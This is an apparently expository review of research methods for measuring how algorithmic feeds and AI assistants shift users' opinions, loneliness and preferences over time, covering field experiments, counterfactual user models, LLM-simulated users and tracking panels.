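In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X that tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithmic feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished it, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers paid everyone $2.50 to use a randomly assigned feed and return for the final survey. They compared chronological users moved to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and algorithmic users moved to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the algorithmic one.

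| Outcome | Switching on (SD) | Switching off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Calling the Trump investigations unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching off are significant.

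A small sample can't explain why switching off had no detectable effect, since that comparison had three times as many people as the one for switching on. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the combined index of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes the −0.12 SD of a full reversal. The two effects add up to 0.14 SD, nearly three standard errors from the zero expected if switching off undid switching on.

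Slow fading can't explain why starting the algorithm had an effect and stopping it had none, either. If the algorithm's influence lasted and kept building up, the people who stayed on it would have moved away from those who left. An influence has to level off and then last to produce both results.

Following an account fits that description, because people do it once and then keep seeing the posts. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people moved onto the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no detectable difference to whom people followed. As described earlier, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm also contained more conservative posts. That estimate comes from the small minority who let a browser extension record their feeds, and its interval runs from 2.6 to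 15.5 percentage points.

This mechanism probably can't explain the whole 0.12 SD shift. If it did, the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account would have had to move by more than 3 SD on average. That percentage doesn't count people who already followed one such account and added more, but most of the shift still probably came from posts that the algorithm inserted. The followed accounts help to explain why the shift might outlast the algorithm. Testing directly whether it does would require switching the algorithm off again for the people who had just been moved onto it, which Gauthier and colleagues didn't do.

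The other serious explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The researchers reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the results held. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would be on the chronological feed, and this prediction didn't explain who reacted to the algorithm, so demographic differences are an unlikely cause. But the researchers accept that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

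The comparison for people assigned to start using the algorithm is also fairly small, with groups of 626 and 580. At that size, an estimate had to exceed about 0.08 SD to be significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result would have overstated it. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the researchers say they had too few people to test such differences reliably. The 0.12 SD estimate is reasonable evidence that seven weeks of the algorithm changed the opinions of people who had been avoiding it, but much weaker evidence about how it had earlier affected the other three-quarters of users.

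### What a null result on stopping shows

The best-known experiment on feeds assigned people to stop using an algorithmic one. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

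The Facebook experiment could have missed political effects of the algorithm, because everyone in it had already been using the ranked feeds and the control group kept using them. Had Gauthier and colleagues recruited only people on X's default algorithmic feed, they would also have reported no political effect. Facebook users who were switched to the chronological feed kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered under the algorithm. They also saw a more political mix of posts but spent less time looking at the feed, and these changes could have had opposite effects.

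The null result also doesn't show that starting had an effect. X in 2023 had a different owner and a different kind of network from Facebook in 2020. Affective polarisation didn't move in either direction on X, so the X results give no reason to suspect a hidden effect on that outcome at Facebook.

Experiments in which people leave a platform add some support for the idea that followed accounts matter. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Those who deactivated it during the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, although that result missed the preregistered threshold. Unlike changing the feed, leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But leaving also frees up time and removes everything else on the platform, so the difference could have other causes.

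### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Gauthier and colleagues could use only the two feeds that X offered. Other researchers have created new versions with a browser extension, a small program that can alter the pages people see in their web browser. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used one to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down.

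In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Their extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 items each platform sent a user and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets.

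Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. On a 100-degree warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues put the effect in Piccardi's experiment at 2.1 degrees after only ten days. If the effect of changing a feed built up steadily, it should have been larger after months than after ten days. The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of accumulation. Stray and colleagues think their result is close to where the effect would settle, because earlier research suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a platform change.

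Participants didn't know which ranking they had, so they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. On X, by contrast, people knew which feed they were using. The extension's main weakness is that it works only on desktop computers, so anyone who also scrolled on a phone got the platform's usual ranking there. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might therefore see a larger effect. Like an A/B test, this design also misses any drift that the normal and altered rankings both cause.

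### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

People who have never used an AI assistant are getting harder to find, which makes start experiments more difficult and stop experiments more useful. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most used it for practical purposes, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day.

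Using a one-day control group, rather than telling people to carry on as normal, means that everybody agrees to a similar request, so expectations differ less between the groups. It also gives the control group more reason to stay in the study. Even so, 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and a gap like that can bias the estimates.

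Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group. The p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible. People who gave up AI also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). There was no detectable change in their emotional state, general well-being or time spent working.

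The most plausible explanation is that people asked each other for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group described this, such as asking family members for recipes, and 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general. But 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Extra time spent socialising after one week also statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers randomised only AI use, and people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have gone out more.

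This effect could be drift, withdrawal or novelty, and how it developed helps distinguish them. If people were only enjoying an unusual two weeks, the effect should fade. Instead, the gap in time spent socialising widened by about 0.024 SD a day, although two weeks may be too short to see a reversal. Withdrawal should worsen people's moods or lengthen their working hours, and the study found neither. But the researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of those who depend on it most.

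The experiment therefore mainly estimates how two weeks of ordinary use affect people who already use ChatGPT habitually. It doesn't show that they became lonelier over their years of using it. Zhao and colleagues did find that loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, which is what gradual drift would produce. The size of the fall didn't depend on how much time people spent with AI each day. But the researchers couldn't assign account age at random, and people who opened an account early differ from later adopters in many ways.

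Two weeks after the experiment ended, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the 14-day group. Two weeks without AI may have lasting effects, or the group may never have fully resumed using it, since they reported spending less time with AI than the control group (0.43 SD). Use did not differ significantly in the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them, so it's unclear which explanation is right. The 14-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous at the follow-up (0.18 SD each), but not at the end of the 14 days.

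The study also calls for some caution because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71, and people paid that much to live without AI may look harder for benefits of doing so. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so an effect a third of that size needs repeating in a larger study. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but, according to the researchers, had no part in the design or analysis.

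### Starting to talk to a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to start chatting with Replika, an AI companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The games took the same time and also involved typing on a screen, so any difference between the groups should come from the companion rather than from having a new daily task.

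The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or people's own ratings of how the activity had affected their relationships. But with 155 people completing it, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger. It would usually have missed an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found, or even one twice as large.

The groups differed on one outcome. After one week, people talking to Replika scored higher on a three-question scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was about the same after two weeks and had disappeared by the end of the third. This looks like a novelty effect, but chance may have played a part because the researchers compared several outcomes at several dates. It is also unclear whether the higher scores were good for people. Guingrich and Graziano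 describe them as a greater desire to connect with others, but someone who felt worse could give the same answers.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), but how humanlike they found it had no significant relationship with their scores on the social health scale. People who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported larger effects from the games (a correlation of 0.33). Some of this pattern probably reflects how people answer questions about influence rather than how much a chatbot changed them.

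Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word game group. Three weeks of required use didn't turn most people into regular users. The trial estimates the effects of the first few weeks of use on people who mostly would never have started, so it provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion app, whose preferences, beliefs and habits are the most likely to drift.

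### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues' data on whom people confide in came from a 28-day experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment assigned each of the 981 participants to one of the three kinds of conversation topic and to one of three versions of the chatbot, which used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. This made nine groups.

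Across all nine groups, loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the four weeks. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every participant used it. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, and they showed small effects. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those using text (regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

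Adjusting for time makes these comparisons less reliable, because the version itself affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and people with the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore about average among engaging-voice users but unusually keen among text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier from the start, or to become lonelier for other reasons, matching people on minutes will make the voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect on it. The safest comparison is between the groups as assigned, without this adjustment.

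The same caution applies to the finding that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for people's starting levels but didn't assign anyone to use it more, so something else, such as a bad month, could have made people both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

The trial estimates differences between versions over four weeks, and these partly reflect novelty, since about 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Daily use stayed fairly level throughout, but it had little room to fall because participants had to complete a session every day. The trial may also have missed early changes in dependence, because the researchers first measured it after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

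### Checking that people did what the study asked

All these results depend on participants doing as asked, and asking them whether they did isn't enough. Guingrich and Graziano required timestamped screenshots at the start and end of each daily session, and one of the researchers checked every one. This worked well, with participants completing an average of 6.6 days a week, but it takes a great deal of work and can't prove that someone stayed away from a system such as ChatGPT.

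A browser extension can help people abstain from AI assistants and check whether they comply. Zhao and colleagues' extension blocked 36 web addresses of common AI assistants and every page under them. It also read the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, including those on phones and other devices, and recorded the date of the first message sent during the abstinence period. Among people who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. The extension couldn't detect use of a rival assistant's phone app, so the researchers relied on participants' reports for that.

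On X, the extension recorded which feed people were on and saved the first 100 posts of both feeds. Of the people who ran it, 89% were on their assigned feed, reassuringly close to the 85% of the full sample who said they had kept to theirs. But the two figures cover different groups, and people willing to install monitoring software are probably more conscientious than average. A check at the time of a survey is also weak evidence of which feed people used in the weeks between surveys.

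Researchers can estimate the effect on people who follow their assignment by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in actual use between the groups. Suppose an experiment compares an algorithmic feed with another feed, and 85% of each group use their assigned feed while the rest use the other one. Then 85% of one group and 15% of the other use the algorithmic feed, a difference of 70 percentage points, so an intention-to-treat effect of 0.07 SD becomes 0.10 SD. Dividing by 85% would give 0.08 SD, which is too low because it ignores the people in the control group who used the algorithmic feed anyway.

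Dividing an experiment's effect by its compliance rate assumes that people either comply completely or not at all, but in a deactivation experiment, many people lapse partway. Dividing Zhao and colleagues' 0.10 SD by 81% gives about 0.12 SD, but they counted anyone who sent a single message as having broken the rules. Someone who first used AI on day 12 had still gone 11 days without it, so the effect of full compliance is probably closer to 0.10 SD than to 0.12 SD.

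## Models that estimate how users would have changed anyway

A counterfactual user model is meant to estimate what long-standing users of an AI system would be like today if they had never started using it. An experiment that asks them to stop can't show this. Researchers fit the model to records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate the same people with a different system or with none. Before releasing a new recommender, a company could also use such a model to estimate how much drift the recommender would cause.

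In many of these models, researchers choose the rule for how preferences change. Lankireddy and colleagues assume that tastes move towards whatever the system recommends. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, start a simulated film recommender from real data but use their own equations for how users' interests develop. Such models show the consequences of an assumption about people but don't test whether it is true. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network on logs to learn how preferences change.

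### From menus and choices to preferences

Carroll and colleagues treat each user as having a hidden state z, which contains the user's preferences u and anything else that affects how they will change, such as what they expect the feed to show next. At each step, the user sees a menu of items and picks one, and is more likely to pick items that better match u. Their next state depends on their current state and on the menu. Researchers can see the menus and the choices, but not z or u.

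The network takes a user's past menus and choices and estimates a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. A choice model combines these estimates with the next menu to predict the probability that the user picks each item. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match users' actual choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a user is either a news fan, who gives news a weight of 0.75 and comedy 0.25, or a comedy fan, with the weights reversed. The network starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance. On a menu with equal amounts of both, a news fan picks news 75% of the time and a comedy fan 25% of the time. If the user picks news, the network should raise the probability that they are a news fan to 75%. If the logs also show that news fans turn to comedy after seeing a lot of it, a well-trained network will lower that probability after a run of comedy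 menus.

To simulate a new recommender, researchers let it choose the next menu for a user, draw the user's choice at random from the predicted probabilities, and add both to the user's history. The network then outputs a new belief, and the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the user's preferences would develop.

This forecasts what would happen from now on. To estimate what existing users would be like if they had used a different recommender from the start, Carroll and colleagues train another network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices, then start the simulation from those preferences. In their tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than forecasts, probably because the inferred preferences contained errors and the simulated feed differed from those in the training data.

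### Safe shifts and the distance from them

The method also needs a baseline for the simulated preferences. Carroll and colleagues use "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. The crudest is no change, so that u stays at its initial value. Another is the natural shift, which they estimate by simulating the same users with a recommender that shows random items.

To calculate how far a recommender has taken someone from a safe shift, they add up the gap between the two scores described earlier, with actual and with safe preferences, over all the items the user picked:

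distance = sum over all steps t of [u(t) · x(t) − u_safe(t) · x(t)]

They then average this over the simulated runs. In an invented example, a user starts with u = (0.75, 0.25), where the numbers are weights for news and comedy. A news item is (1, 0) and a comedy item is (0, 1). The network has learned that preferences move 20% of the way towards the average item on the menu at each step. A new recommender shows three comedy items for every news item, so its average item is (0.25, 0.75). After one step:

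u(1) = 0.8 × (0.75, 0.25) + 0.2 × (0.25, 0.75) = (0.65, 0.35)

A random feed, drawn from a catalogue with equal amounts of both, has an average item of (0.5, 0.5) and would give (0.70, 0.30). After a second step, the user's preferences are (0.57, 0.43) with the new recommender and would be (0.66, 0.34) with the random feed. If the user picks comedy both times, the scores are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
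|---|---|---|---|
| With actual preferences | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| With natural preferences | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| With initial preferences | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The distance is 0.14 from the natural shift and 0.28 from the initial preferences. But if the user picks the news item both times, the distance from the natural shift is −0.14, although their preferences have moved just as far. Averaged over the choices this user is likely to make, that distance is only about 0.05. The measure captures how much the shift raised the user's engagement with what they picked, so researchers who want the size of the shift should also report the difference in the weights (0.09 after two steps).

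### Results with simulated users

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, with engagement highest when the two pointed the same way. Users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. The researchers made choices more predictable, and engagement therefore higher, for users with preferences near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

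With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, moved some of them towards 270 degrees. A long-horizon recommender, trained to maximise engagement over the whole run, moved them there much more strongly. The researchers also trained versions of both with a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. The scores are totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs, and the last column is the engagement score minus the score with natural preferences.

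| Recommender | Engagement | Score with initial preferences | Score with natural preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its users picked items they would have disliked under their natural preferences. The penalty removed most of the gap between users' preferences and their natural ones. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

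These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which researchers wouldn't have for real people. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the same scores with their trained network, the distance from the natural shift was 3.53 for the long-horizon recommender (true value 8.58) and 1.54 for the penalised version (true value 0.71). The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but put the gap between them at about 2 when it was really about 8. That may be accurate enough for choosing between recommenders, but it is a large error for measuring drift.

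The researchers also gave the network a choice model with the wrong values for how predictable people's choices are. The network's estimates of users' preferences stayed close to those of an exact calculation that used the true rules, but they were worse when the choice model was more seriously wrong. The wrong choice models also predicted new choices less accurately, so researchers with real data could pick the best of several models by checking how well each one predicts new choices.

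This test was fairly easy because the incorrect model had the right form and only its parameter values were wrong. A choice model for a real feed might leave out a factor, such as an item's position on the screen, and the network could then count that factor's effects as changes in taste.

### What has to be true of the data

The network can only learn how people respond to feeds similar to those in its training data. In the simulated experiments, half the data came from a recommender that picked at random among 72 kinds of menu, and half from one that showed the fully random menu 80% of the time. About two-fifths of the menus were therefore the random feed that the network later had to simulate. Real platforms rarely show anyone a random feed for long. Even in KuaiRand, the Kuaishou dataset described earlier, no separate group of users saw only random videos, according to *When Category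 Means Move* (2026). Such data can show how people respond to an occasional random video, but not how their tastes would develop over months of seeing only random videos.

The method also assumes that nothing outside the feed affects both what people see and what they come to like. In the example of a feed and an election, interest in politics rose by 12 points, of which the feed caused 4. Suppose the people whose interest the election raised most also searched for political news, and the platform responded by filling their feeds with politics. Interest would then have grown fastest among people with political feeds, and a network trained only on feeds and clicks might attribute most of the 12 points to the feed. If the election had instead affected everyone equally, the network's estimate of the natural shift would include the election's effect, so it would be about right for that year but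 too high for a year without an election.

Influences outside the feed seem to be common. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, traced 180 purchases and similar events on Kuaishou back through users' histories. In 82% of cases, the path included more than one part of the app, such as videos, search, live streams and the shop. Over 60% of the decisions drew on something from more than three days earlier. A model fitted only to video menus would leave out much of this, as well as everything that happens off the app.

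Even a model that predicts choices perfectly could be wrong about preferences. Suppose one network is certain that a user likes news and comedy equally, while another gives the user a 50% chance of being a news fan and a 50% chance of being a comedy fan. Both make the same prediction about the user's next choice from a menu with equal amounts of each. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it did little harm in their simulations, where they had restricted the shapes that the network's beliefs could take. With real people, researchers could check the estimates against choices from a fixed test menu that was left out of the training data.

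### Whether a random feed stands in for no system

Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how preferences would change if users could see and consider all content. Random menus stop a recommender from steering users, but they aren't a neutral baseline, because what they show depends on the catalogue. If 40% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, about 40% of a random feed will be too. In Kalra's experiment in India, people with a random feed spent less time on the platform and appeared to go looking for posts the feed no longer showed them. A simulation in which users always pick something from the menu leaves out both responses.

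Other baselines give quite different results. Zielnicki and colleagues used their Netflix model to simulate replacing the current recommender with simpler ones. They measured the concentration of viewing with an index that rises when people collectively watch fewer different titles.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
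| A basic version of the kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

The current recommender makes viewing slightly more concentrated than random titles would, but much more varied than a popularity list would. Without any recommender, people would still hear about popular shows from friends and the press, so a popularity list may be closer to "no system" than a random feed is. Researchers should probably report the shift the recommender causes relative to both baselines, and treat it as well established only if it is in the same direction in both comparisons.

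Assistants have no obvious equivalent of a random feed, since nobody would keep using a chatbot that gave random answers. A researcher could instead simulate a neutral assistant, like the comparison chatbot in the experiment on sycophancy, but the estimated "natural" shift would then include any effect the neutral assistant has on people.

### Models fitted to real users

Zielnicki and colleagues come close to applying the method to real people. In their Netflix model, a network computes each person's current preference weights from their viewing history, so the weights change as the person watches more. The randomized experiment described earlier tests the model more strongly than predicting choices from the same logs would, because the model had to predict the effect of an intervention.

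But the experiment lasted only five weeks, and the simulations of other recommenders measured engagement and concentration, not how tastes would have developed. The model also needs a lot of data. When the researchers fitted it to 1% of the 2 million users, its fit to the experimental results was nearly 60% worse, so an independent researcher with a panel of 20,000 people could expect much poorer estimates.

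Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, simulated accounts instead of preferences. They took 125 real histories of 120 videos each, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos. One then continued with the user's real history, and the other three each followed a rule, such as always playing the top suggestion. On average, the rule-following accounts saw less partisan videos than the real users had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers.

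This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pulling those users towards more extreme videos at the time. It is much weaker evidence about drift, because a bot has no tastes that could change. The researchers attribute the difference between the accounts to users' own preferences, but years of recommendations before the study may have partly shaped those preferences.

### Language models as simulated users

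Other researchers simulate the user with a language model instead of modeling hidden preferences. This is cheap and works for assistants as well as feeds, since the model can hold a conversation. To replace people in a study of drift, the model must accurately reproduce how they change over time, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models could predict a single step of belief change. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six language models then simulated each participant from demographic details and personality scores, with and without the person's initial views. Without the initial views, all six failed to predict people's final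 answers. With the initial views, five of the six showed no statistically significant bias in either direction, though their answers for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average on a five-point scale.

A small bias could still add up over many simulated conversations. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.06 points either side, so the study could easily miss a bias of 0.03 points. If none of it faded, a bias of that size would reach 1.5 points after 50 conversations. The language models also changed their views more often than people did, but by less each time. A simulation built from them would therefore tend to drift slowly and steadily, even if real people mostly kept their views and occasionally changed them a lot. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the simulated views move away from realistic ones over successive rounds until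 the model can no longer predict the next change.

Predicting behaviour over months is also hard. Chen and colleagues gave language models three-month histories of 200 Kuaishou users and asked them to predict what each user did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. The models overestimated how often people act and made users too similar and unrealistically positive. Since they underestimate dissatisfaction, they would probably miss users who are about to leave.

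Chen and colleagues also compared the Kuaishou users with those in a synthetic dataset. The set of topics a user engaged with changed by 63% from one day to the next for real users and by 17% for synthetic ones. These figures measure daily fluctuations, which also depend on what the feed showed, and not how far anyone's preferences moved over the three months. The two datasets also differ in ways other than whether the users are real.

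Researchers often instruct a simulated user to have a certain level of activity, which is supposed to affect only how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that this trait also changes what the simulated user appears to like, which distorts measures of satisfaction. In a study of drift, simulated heavy users might therefore differ from light users before either had seen anything. Simulated users of an assistant reproduced only some of the patterns found with real participants in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). In both groups, asking for a solution prompted the assistant to give the answer. But when users thought aloud, the assistant was less likely to give the answer to real participants and more likely to give it to simulated ones.

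Training on real behaviour may help. *Mirroring Users* (2025) adapted language models to feedback from users of recommender systems and reports that the simulated users then matched real preferences much better. But this feedback reflects what the recommenders chose to show, and matching people's current tastes is easier than predicting how those tastes will change. Using newer models may not be enough, since Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models didn't always do better. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, as an unsolved task.

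*PRISM-X* (2026) ran an experiment with real people and also simulated each participant using that person's profile. In one condition, the simulated users ranked transcripts of the real conversations. In the other, they held their own conversations with the AI models before ranking them, which is harder but closer to what a study of drift would need. Researchers could extend this design to drift by running an experiment for several months, creating the simulated users from only the participants' initial answers, and recording the predicted difference between the groups before the real results come in.

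## Panels that link surveys to browsing and app records

The quality of a simulation of how people change depends on the records of real people behind it. Researchers can collect such records with a panel, a group of people who answer the same survey every few months. A panel can run for years, while most independent experiments on feeds and assistants last a few weeks. If members also let researchers record what they do online, the researchers can compare changes in each person's answers with what that person saw and did between surveys. But researchers don't assign members to use a system, so it is harder to tell what caused a change than in an experiment.

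### Recruitment and consent

The quickest way to start is to buy data from an existing panel, which saves months of recruitment but limits researchers to what the panel company collects. To study how Americans come across AI on the web, Pew Research Center (2025) bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 adults from a survey panel whose members had agreed to install a tracking app. The records listed about 2.5 million visits to 1.1 million web addresses.

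Researchers who want to decide what to record have to run the tracking themselves. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a system that GESIS, a German social science institute, has run for more than two years with over 1,000 people who also answer its surveys. Participants install an extension in Chrome or Firefox, which starts recording only after they consent and log in. Each record includes the version of the consent form in force at the time. This is useful in a long panel because researchers may later want to collect something new, such as conversations with assistants, and some members will refuse.

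It makes sense to ask for consent to surveys and to tracking separately, so that people who refuse tracking can stay in the surveys. Researchers can then check whether their answers change differently from those of people who accepted.

The most useful panel members are those who haven't started using the system, because researchers can record their views before any exposure. Some will start during the panel, but nobody knows in advance who, so researchers have to ask everyone the full set of questions from the first survey onwards.

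### What each record misses

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Addresses, clicks, scrolling and copies of pages | Phone apps, other computers and blocked pages |
| List of web addresses | Which pages a person visited and when | What the pages contained, and untracked devices |
| Phone logger | Usually which apps were open and for how long | What appeared on the screen, and other devices |
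| Donated history | The platform's own record, often from all of a person's devices | Deleted or logged-out use, and often items the person saw but didn't open |

Some of the gaps are deliberate. On webmail, the GESIS extension records only the name of the site, not the page's content. On pornography sites, it removes the name too. Participants can also switch on a private mode that hides everything for up to 15 minutes at a time. The extension applies these rules on the participant's own computer, so the sensitive parts never reach the researchers.

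Private mode leaves a marker in the data, so researchers can count the hidden periods, but these are unlikely to be random. Someone may well switch it on before asking an assistant about their marriage, and such conversations are the most useful ones for a study of loneliness. Researchers must also weigh privacy against missing data when they decide what to record from an assistant's website. Copying the page saves the assistant's answers and whatever the person typed about themselves and their family, while recording only the site's name loses both.

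A browser extension also misses phone apps. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates more than 550 million monthly users for ChatGPT's mobile app and close to 500 million devices visiting its website in August 2025. Many people use both, but a panel that records only desktop browsing probably misses a large share of conversations.

Donated histories can fill this gap. Participants download their own records from a platform and upload them to the researchers. Usable files can be hard to get, however. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, collected YouTube histories from 1,149 people who had each been offered $5. Another 466 people sent TikTok files, but only 119 of the files contained a watch history. Researchers can avoid some of this loss by checking each file as it arrives, while the participant is still there to try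 again.

### How far reported use departs from logged use

Asking people how much they use a system is much cheaper than recording their use, but Ramirez and colleagues describe surveys of media use as often inaccurate and systematically biased. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared the survey answers of 24 people with the ChatGPT histories they donated. The two agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT, though people reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than were logged.

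The survey and the histories differed much more on how people used it. The share of people whose typical request was a paragraph long was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, and the share whose typical request was a single line was about 42 points lower. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, against two in the survey. People seem to remember long, careful requests and forget quick ones, which may make up much of a regular user's exposure. The study was small and didn't match each person's answers to their own history, so it can't show how wrong any individual was.

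Reports and records also differed in the experiment on giving up ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment ended, only the reports showed a clear gap in use between the groups.

Random errors in reported use make a real relationship look weaker. Suppose logged use has a correlation of 0.20 with later loneliness, and reported use has a correlation of 0.5 with logged use. If people's errors are unrelated to loneliness, reported use will have a correlation of only 0.10 with loneliness, and a study will need about four times as many people to detect it. Errors that depend on mood are worse, because they can make a relationship appear where none exists. If lonely and sociable people both spend 30 minutes a day with an assistant, but lonely people remember it as 45, a survey will wrongly show that lonely people use it more.

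Logs also show how unevenly people use AI. According to PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI*, a study of 14 million website visits found that AI sites made up less than 1% of most people's browsing. Network Science Institute's *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* puts language models at 2.9% of time spent online on desktop computers, slightly more than news. Both figures can be right because a few heavy users raise the average. A panel of the general public will therefore contain few heavy users unless researchers recruit extra ones.

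### Saving what the systems said

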